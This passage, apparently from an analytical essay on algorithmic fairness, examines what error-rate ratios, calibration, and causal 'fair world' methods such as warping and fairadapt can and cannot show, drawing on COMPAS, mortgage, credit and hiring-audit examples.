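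The philosopher Clinton Castro gives an example in which the false positive rate fails in a similar way. A court offers free anger management counselling to defendants whom an accurate, calibrated system rates as likely to be violent. Men get more false positives than women, but a false positive here means only that someone gets counselling he did not need.

Fleisher suggests that an auditor first decide which moral reasons matter in the situation and then ask what results a fair system would produce, given what is known about the groups. Suppose a credit score helps consumers judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, so a lack of calibration would be evidence that the score is unfair. If base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will normally have unequal false positive rates, so the auditor learns little about fairness from finding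 them.

An example with invented figures shows how much this context matters. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and 60% of unfair models have a false positive rate ratio above 1.25. If 50% of fair models also have such a ratio because base rates differ, finding one raises the probability that the model is unfair from 50% to only 55%. If the groups have similar risks and only 5% of fair models have such a ratio, the probability rises to 92%.

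Fleisher considers the unequal false positive rates strong evidence that COMPAS is unfair. These errors harm people whom courts jail unnecessarily, and he thinks this outweighs the evidence from calibration. He also attributes the difference in base rates to injustice, such as unequal opportunities and biased policing. Long agrees that policing may be biased, and adds that COMPAS is presented as measuring the risk of reoffending when it can only measure the risk of a new arrest. But he would correct that error directly instead of adjusting thresholds until false positive rates match.

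Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about where the unfairness lies. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the false positive rates may draw attention to a real injustice even though the scores accurately predict arrests.

### What concept of fairness do the ratios assume?

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues object that researchers propose fairness measures and methods for improving them but rarely say what fairness is. They base their own definition on decisions about people. In their view, a model only makes estimates, so it cannot be unfair by itself, but it can lead someone to treat people unfairly.

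They say society has to settle three questions before it can judge the treatment: what makes two people equal for the purpose of the decision, which attributes should not count, and how treatment should depend on the remaining differences. Computing the five ratios doesn't settle any of them. For a loan, the relevant quantity might be the applicant's chance of repaying. Treatment is then fair if it follows an agreed rule based on that chance, and the rule never treats someone worse for having a better chance.

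This standard applies to individuals. A model is "individually well-calibrated" if its estimate for each person equals that person's true chance, which is much stricter than calibration by group. Any model has limited facts about each person, so it gives the same score to people whose chances differ. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that even the best model those facts allow may treat nearly everyone somewhat unfairly.

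Suppose the 500 people in group B whom the bank scores at 0.6 include 300 with a 90% chance of repaying and 200 with a 15% chance. Their average chance is still 60%, so the original scores are calibrated. If the bank learned to tell these people apart and kept its threshold, it would approve only the 300. Accuracy for group B would rise from 0.75 to 0.89, and precision from 0.60 to 0.90. The false positive rate ratio would fall from 1.54 to 0.23. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but by this standard the original set is unfair to either the 200 or the 300, because it gives them the same score despite their different chances of repaying.

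An auditor cannot check the standard directly, because each person repays or defaults only once and nobody observes an individual's true chance of default. Bothmann and colleagues recommend checking calibration in every identifiable subgroup, not just in broad groups such as women and men.

When protected attributes affect the outcome, the standard is each person's chance in the FiND world. The bank's scores could then be exactly right about the real world and still be the wrong basis for a decision. Hedden would be more likely to attribute that unfairness to society or to how people use the predictions, and he points out that changing taxes or decision thresholds may be a better remedy than changing the algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what "unfair" should describe, so calculating ratios cannot resolve it.

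### Why the best model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues find that when data are representative and accurate prediction serves everyone's interests, the best possible model usually still performs unequally across groups. This is because accuracy and similar measures are averages over people, and groups often have different proportions of people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

The gaps to expect depend on how the groups came to differ. The table describes the best possible model that does not use group membership, and the examples are only illustrative.

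| How the groups differ | Example | Same score, same chance? | Equal true and false positive rates? | What explains the gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only (covariate shift) | Incomes differ, but people with the same income repay equally often | Yes | Not guaranteed | Different features or scores |
| How common the label is (label shift) | An illness is more common in one group but has the same symptoms | Not guaranteed | Yes | Different base rates |
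| Chances given the features (outcome shift) | One group has more family help with debts, which the data omit | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | None of these alone |
| Features given the label (presentation shift) | An illness is equally common but has different symptoms | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | None of these alone |

If the best possible model uses group membership, a score means the same thing in every group under all four structures. Differences between groups in how the scores are spread then explain any gaps in error rates.

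Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to test these explanations. The analyst chooses what to hold constant, such as features, labels or scores, and weights the whole population to match one group's mixture of them. If the model then performs equally well on the weighted population and on the group, the difference in mixture explains the gap.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of straightforward applicants and 60% of borderline ones, whatever their group. Group A has 800 straightforward applicants and 200 borderline ones, while group B has 200 straightforward and 800 borderline. The model's accuracy is 84% for group A and 66% for group B, a ratio of 0.79. Weighting all applicants to match group B's mix gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, the same as group B's actual accuracy, so the gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of applicants.

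If the model were right about only 50% of group B's borderline applicants, its accuracy for the group would be 58%, and the weighted figure would be 59.6%. The 1.6-point gap shows that the mixture is only part of the explanation, but it is much smaller than the 10-point difference between the model's accuracy on group A's borderline applicants and on group B's. The gap is small because most borderline applicants belong to group B, so the weighted figure largely reflects the model's accuracy on group B itself.

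Simulations of each causal structure generally matched the theory. Using group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the features already revealed people's groups. The improvement appeared in net benefit, a measure that combines the true and false positive rates according to how much each kind of error matters. It did not always appear in both rates separately, because they often rose or fell together.

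Pfohl and colleagues then used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. The performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups had different explanations in the two tasks. For income, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only slightly. For insurance, adding them improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in features generally did not explain the gaps. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the results test particular explanations without establishing the whole cause.

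The method can fail to flag a bad model. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model that ignores group membership performs equally well across groups on people with the same features, so the test finds no unexplained gap. The method also has few people to compare when groups barely overlap. No one in the bank's group A has the same score as anyone in group B, so weighting by score would compare each group only with itself.

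Biased data can also mislead, because a model may be calibrated in the data but not in the population if both a person's group and their outcome affect whether they enter the dataset. Finally, the method assumes that predicting the label accurately is compatible with fairness, which critics of COMPAS dispute when the label is a new arrest.

### When a gap points to a fault

Gaps are most useful when they help an analyst find an error that someone can fix. In the census study, scores for the group labelled "Other" were miscalibrated when the income model did not use race and ethnicity. Adding them as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have made up too little of the data for the shared model to fit it well. Here the gap was due to a fault in the model, because a better one was possible with the same data.

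Northpointe's rule can help find such cases. But room B in Hedden's example also fits the rule, with a true positive rate ratio of 0.67 and a false positive rate ratio of 1.33, even though no better prediction is possible there. Fitting the rule shows that prediction is worse for a group, but not whether anyone could improve it.

An analyst can investigate whether a gap is avoidable by training a separate model for the group, adding records or features, and testing the results on new people. If predictions improve, at least part of the original gap was avoidable. Long accepts that people can then legitimately complain even about calibrated scores, because the procedure exposed them to more risk of error than necessary. If predictions do not improve, the group may be harder to predict, or the data may lack the information that would help. A developer cannot tell these possibilities apart from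 the ratio alone.

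## Can the ratios prove or disprove that a method works?

Equal ratios cannot prove that a fairness method works, because a useless method can also produce them. If the method's target implies equal ratios, though, a gap too large to be chance can show that the method missed that target. In the paper that introduced warping, Bothmann and colleagues take the stricter view that the ratios are "neither suitable for proving nor for disproving that our method works".

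They argue that measures such as demographic parity do not express a clearly defined concept of fairness and so cannot settle whether a model is unfair. They infer that the measures cannot serve as quality criteria for warping either. This does not follow, because warping aims only to recover the FiND world, where gender has no effect on the outcome. If the ratios have known values in that world, they can help test whether warping has reached it, even if they do not define fairness.

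Bothmann and colleagues' warning about comparing accuracy between worlds also applies to the mortgage tests by Leininger, Bothmann and colleagues. The AUC was 0.716 on real data and 0.713 on warped data, but the two models predict different outcomes, so the lower AUC does not mean that warping made the predictions slightly worse.

### Why parity should hold in the FiND world

Leininger and colleagues nevertheless treat near-parity as a sign of success, because they can derive all the usual parities from the definition of the FiND world. In plain steps, the argument is:

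1. In the FiND world, gender affects neither an applicant's characteristics nor the outcome. If nothing else links them to gender, men and women have the same mixture of characteristics and outcomes.
2. The model calculates its predictions from those characteristics alone, so men and women also have the same mixture of predictions and outcomes.
3. Each of the four cells in the table of outcomes therefore contains the same share of men as of women. Every measure calculated from the cells is equal, apart from chance.

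The groups' whole mixture of cases has to match, not just their base rates and selection rates. When Bothmann and colleagues warped men's data to women's level, both rates matched, but the false positive rate ratio rose to 1.44. To get from separate matches to a joint match, the formal proof relies on a rule that holds for the causal graph of the FiND world, but warped data need not obey it.

The condition that nothing else links gender to the data also matters. If a bank advertises mostly to younger women and older men, its female applicants will be younger on average than its male applicants. If age affects repayment, the base rates will then differ even if gender has no effect on anyone's finances. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs cannot represent data with this kind of selection, or with unmeasured common causes.

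The published results are ratios, where 1 means no gap between the groups. In the Wisconsin mortgage data, the selection-rate ratio rose from 0.809 to 0.994 after warping. In the simulation, the ratios for selection rates, error rates and precision ranged from 0.964 to 0.982 after warping, from 0.972 to 0.984 after fairadapt, and from 0.987 to 0.991 in the FiND world.

Each figure is 1 minus the difference between the groups' rates, not a ratio of those rates. Leininger and colleagues describe a figure of 0.782, for false positive rates in the simulated real data, as a difference of 22%. The two calculations can give quite different results. The lenders themselves approved 48.6% of black applicants and 67.9% of white ones, which gives 0.81 as 1 minus the difference but 0.72 as a ratio.

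With a gap of 19.1 percentage points, the original mortgage model could pass the four-fifths rule only if it approved at least 95.5% of white applicants. A reader who mistook the 0.809 for a ratio would think that the model passed.

### Parity without success

If a developer replaced every recorded outcome with a coin toss and predicted it with a second toss, all five measures would be about 0.50 in both groups, so all five ratios would be close to 1. On 10,000 cases, 31% of them women, as in Bothmann and colleagues' training data, the coin tosses would pass an average of 4.7 of the five checks at a tolerance of 0.95. The warped data passed 4.70 and the FiND world 4.60.

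Both coin tosses are necessary. If the developer tossed a coin for the predictions but kept the original labels, each group's precision would equal its base rate, and the invented bank's precision ratio would be 0.60.

Checking accuracy would expose the coins, but weak models can be harder to spot. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI tools that screen résumés, describes an "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a tool seems unbiased because it is bad at its task. The paper points out that fairness audits often assume the tool is competent.

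A model can also be reasonably accurate and reach parity when the method has only partly worked. In the mortgage data, 70.2% of black applicants and 62.9% of white applicants had a high debt-to-income ratio. Fairadapt was supposed to remove the effect of race on debt, but afterwards 66.5% of black applicants still had a high ratio, so about half the gap remained. Differences in age or gender, which the method does not change, might explain some of the remaining gap. Yet all four of fairadapt's parity figures were 0.989 or higher.

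Pooling can hide disparities too. Suppose an employer uses a model for two jobs, each with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. For the first job, the model selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and for the second it does the reverse. The pooled selection rate is 30% for both groups, although for each job the model selects one group at twice the rate of the other.

Pymetrics, which sells hiring algorithms, had published audits that pooled its results across jobs and found no measurable bias, HR Dive reports. Outside researchers then analysed each position separately and found racial disparities affecting more than 25% of black applicants, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

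### What a gap can rule out

If the conditions of the derivation hold and warping recovers the FiND world exactly, any gap between the two groups is due to chance. In Leininger and colleagues' simulation, the gap in false positive rates averaged 3.6 percentage points in the warped data and 1.1 points in the FiND world, where chance creates a small gap in every run. The 2.5-point difference is more than six times its standard error, so warping did not recover the FiND world exactly. For selection rates, the corresponding difference is only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

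The false positive rate ratio of 1.44 is an average over 1,000 runs, so it also counts against exact recovery. Bothmann and colleagues' direct tests missed this problem. They compared the warped data with the FiND world one variable at a time and found almost no differences, but a false positive rate depends on how predictions and outcomes occur together, which tests of single variables cannot check. The ratios can therefore help to disprove the claim that the method recovers the FiND world exactly.

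A gap does not show what went wrong. An incomplete causal graph led to a false positive rate ratio of 0.71, while a correct graph with warping in the opposite direction led to 1.44. Poorly fitting models could also produce a gap.

A gap also doesn't show that the method did more harm than good. With the incomplete graph, the false positive rate ratio moved further from parity, but the gap between men's and women's average predictions shrank by about four-fifths. Women's predicted chances of being a good risk averaged only 2.4 percentage points below their FiND values. A lender might reasonably prefer this result to the original model.

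### Scoring models against biased labels

Biased labels can also mislead anyone who uses the ratios to test a method. A model that copied every label would look equally good for both groups while reproducing all the discrimination in the original decisions.

*Privilege Scores* draws on a distinction that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made in 2021. An analyst who takes a bias-preserving approach assumes that the status quo is neutral and tries to balance a model's error rates against it, while one who takes a bias-transforming approach assumes that it is not neutral and tries to correct it. Equalising error rates on the original labels is bias-preserving. Equalising selection rates can be bias-transforming, because it does not treat the labels as correct. Warping is also bias-transforming, because it changes the labels before the analyst calculates error rates. A false positive rate ratio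 can therefore belong to either approach, depending on whether the analyst calculates it on the original or the warped labels.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, show how much the choice of labels can matter. They used data from an audit study in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The invented applicants differed in age but had comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, a ratio of 0.75. Without discrimination, the two rates should have been about equal.

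Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a company might do to automate its past decisions. The 16% of applicants with the highest scores got a positive prediction. One common intervention, resampling, deletes older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate.

They scored the models against both the employers' decisions and "repaired" labels. To make the repaired labels, they estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks into rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections into callbacks, until the two groups' callback rates matched. The table shows the results for a random forest. A positive gap means that younger applicants had the higher false positive rate, which is an advantage here because a false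 positive is an undeserved callback.

| Training data | Labels used for scoring | False positive rate, younger minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Resampled | Original | −0.031 |
| Resampled | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

On the employers' labels, resampling seemed to have reversed the advantage of younger applicants, but the advantage was still there on the repaired labels. With a neural network it was 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points, which Sariola and colleagues describe as a disparity of about 10%. But because the model selected only 16% of applicants, the false positive rate for older applicants must have been little more than half the rate for younger ones.

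The general warning is more convincing than the exact figures. The published counts imply that the callback rates match after about 408 changed labels in each age group, or 2% of all the labels. Those changes could shift the false positive gap by at most about 0.055, but the reported shift for the random forest is 0.073, so either something other than the labels differed between the two tests or the repair did not work as described. The written procedure also picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated age effect, although the explanation calls for those whose age mattered most.

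Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The audit study measures the gap in callback rates, but the researchers have to rely on a model's estimate of which labels to change. The gap in the last row is low partly because they repaired the training and test labels in the same way. The selection rate ratio would be a simpler check, since it uses no labels and so needs no repair. Because the résumés were comparable, a fair model should select both age groups at about the same rate.

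### Simulations with a known fair world

In a simulation, researchers can generate the fair world and compare a method's output with it directly. The next table shows the average number of ratio checks passed and the share of runs in which statistical tests detected a difference between the transformed data and the FiND world. All figures come from Bothmann and colleagues.

| Setting | Method | Checks passed, out of 5 | Loan size differed | Savings differed | Credit risk differed |
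|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's data changed, correct graph | Warping | 4.70 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Women's data changed, correct graph | Fairadapt | 4.27 | 8.8% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Women's data changed, wrong graph | Warping | 4.00 | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Women's data changed, wrong graph | Fairadapt | 3.59 | 12% | 93% | 90% |
| Men's data changed, correct graph | Warping | 2.53 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
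| Men's data changed, correct graph | Fairadapt | 4.28 | 8.9% | 26.5% | 12.4% |

When the methods changed men's data, fairadapt passed far more ratio checks, but warping did better on the direct tests. With the wrong graph, fairadapt passed only 0.4 fewer checks than warping, but its savings and credit risk data differed from the FiND world in at least 90% of runs. Someone choosing between the methods by counting passed checks would have missed most of this.

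The direct tests also have limits. Bothmann and colleagues used the same random seed for both worlds, which makes the samples more alike and differences harder to detect. The simulation also favoured warping, because warping's models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data. That form is rarely known for real data. Fairadapt used a general method with its default settings.

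### Comparing predictions for individuals

A method can match the fair world on average and still treat individuals arbitrarily. Suppose an analyst replaces each woman's loan, savings and outcome with those of a randomly chosen man of her age. A woman with a good record may then get a bad one. But the data now have the distribution of the FiND world, so all five ratios should be close to 1 and the direct tests should detect no problem.

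Bothmann and colleagues therefore also checked whether the methods identified the right people. They ranked women by how much their predictions changed between the real data and the warped data, then compared this ranking with the one for the FiND world. In the main setting, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.89 for warping and 0.81 for fairadapt. The random replacement would do badly on this test, because a woman's new prediction would depend on another person's record.

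Real data contain no FiND predictions to compare with a model's. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues accept that this makes fairness hard to evaluate and leave measures of a warping method's validity to future research. Individual predictions can still reveal results that need explaining. When Bothmann and colleagues warped the COMPAS data, the predicted chance of reoffending for a 63-year-old non-white man fell from 0.83 to 0.30, after warping reduced his 23 prior offences to 15. For a 55-year-old white man with 33 prior offences, it fell from 0.97 to 0.60, although the method had not changed his record.

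The second fall occurred because the model trained on warped data gave each prior offence about a third of its original weight (0.05 instead of 0.15). In the FiND world that the method aims for, priors should predict reoffending as they do for white defendants in the real data. An analyst could therefore check the new weight by training a model on white defendants alone. If that model also gave priors a weight near 0.05, the change would make sense, but a weight near 0.15 would suggest that warping had distorted the data.

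*Privilege Scores* turns these comparisons into a score for each person by subtracting the predicted chance in the fair world from the predicted chance in the real one. In its invented example, a mortgage applicant named Amina has a predicted repayment chance of 0.30 in the real world and 0.97 in a world without gender effects, so her score is −0.67. To calculate a confidence interval, the method resamples the training data many times and repeats both the warping and the training each time.

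The paper tested the scores on 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. The average error was close to zero, but an individual's score from warping was typically off by about 0.11 (the square root of the published mean squared error, 0.012). When the causal graph was wrong, the typical error rose to 0.13 for warping and 0.15 for fairadapt. The scores are therefore more reliable for groups than for individuals.

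In mortgage data from Louisiana, the expected score was 0.22 higher for white applicants than for non-white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The difference was 0.10 in Wisconsin and 0.04 in New York County. All three estimates depend on an assumed causal graph. The confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for errors in the graph, unless the analyst re-estimates the graph for each new sample.

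### Changing one thing at a time

A comparison before and after an intervention can credit the method with the effect of something else. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, for example, the fairness requirement and the way of choosing thresholds changed together. Warping changes people's characteristics and outcomes, and the warped model also leaves out gender. Bothmann and colleagues' German Credit results include a model that only leaves out gender. Two more controls would help to separate the other effects:

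| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Score the warped model on the original outcomes as well as the warped ones | The effect of new predictions, without new labels |
| Change randomly chosen women from bad to good risks until the base rates match, then train a model | The effect of equal base rates, without causal modelling |

The last control is a stricter version of the coin toss because it keeps everyone's characteristics and most of the original outcomes. If random relabelling brought the ratios as close to 1 as warping does, the ratios would not show that the causal modelling had helped.

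Researchers could test warping on audit data, which record real decisions and for which the correct answer is partly known. In the age study, older applicants had a callback rate 4.6 percentage points lower than younger applicants with comparable skills. If warping works, applying it to these data with age as the protected attribute should give an average effect of about 4.6 points, with almost none of it attributed to differences in skills.
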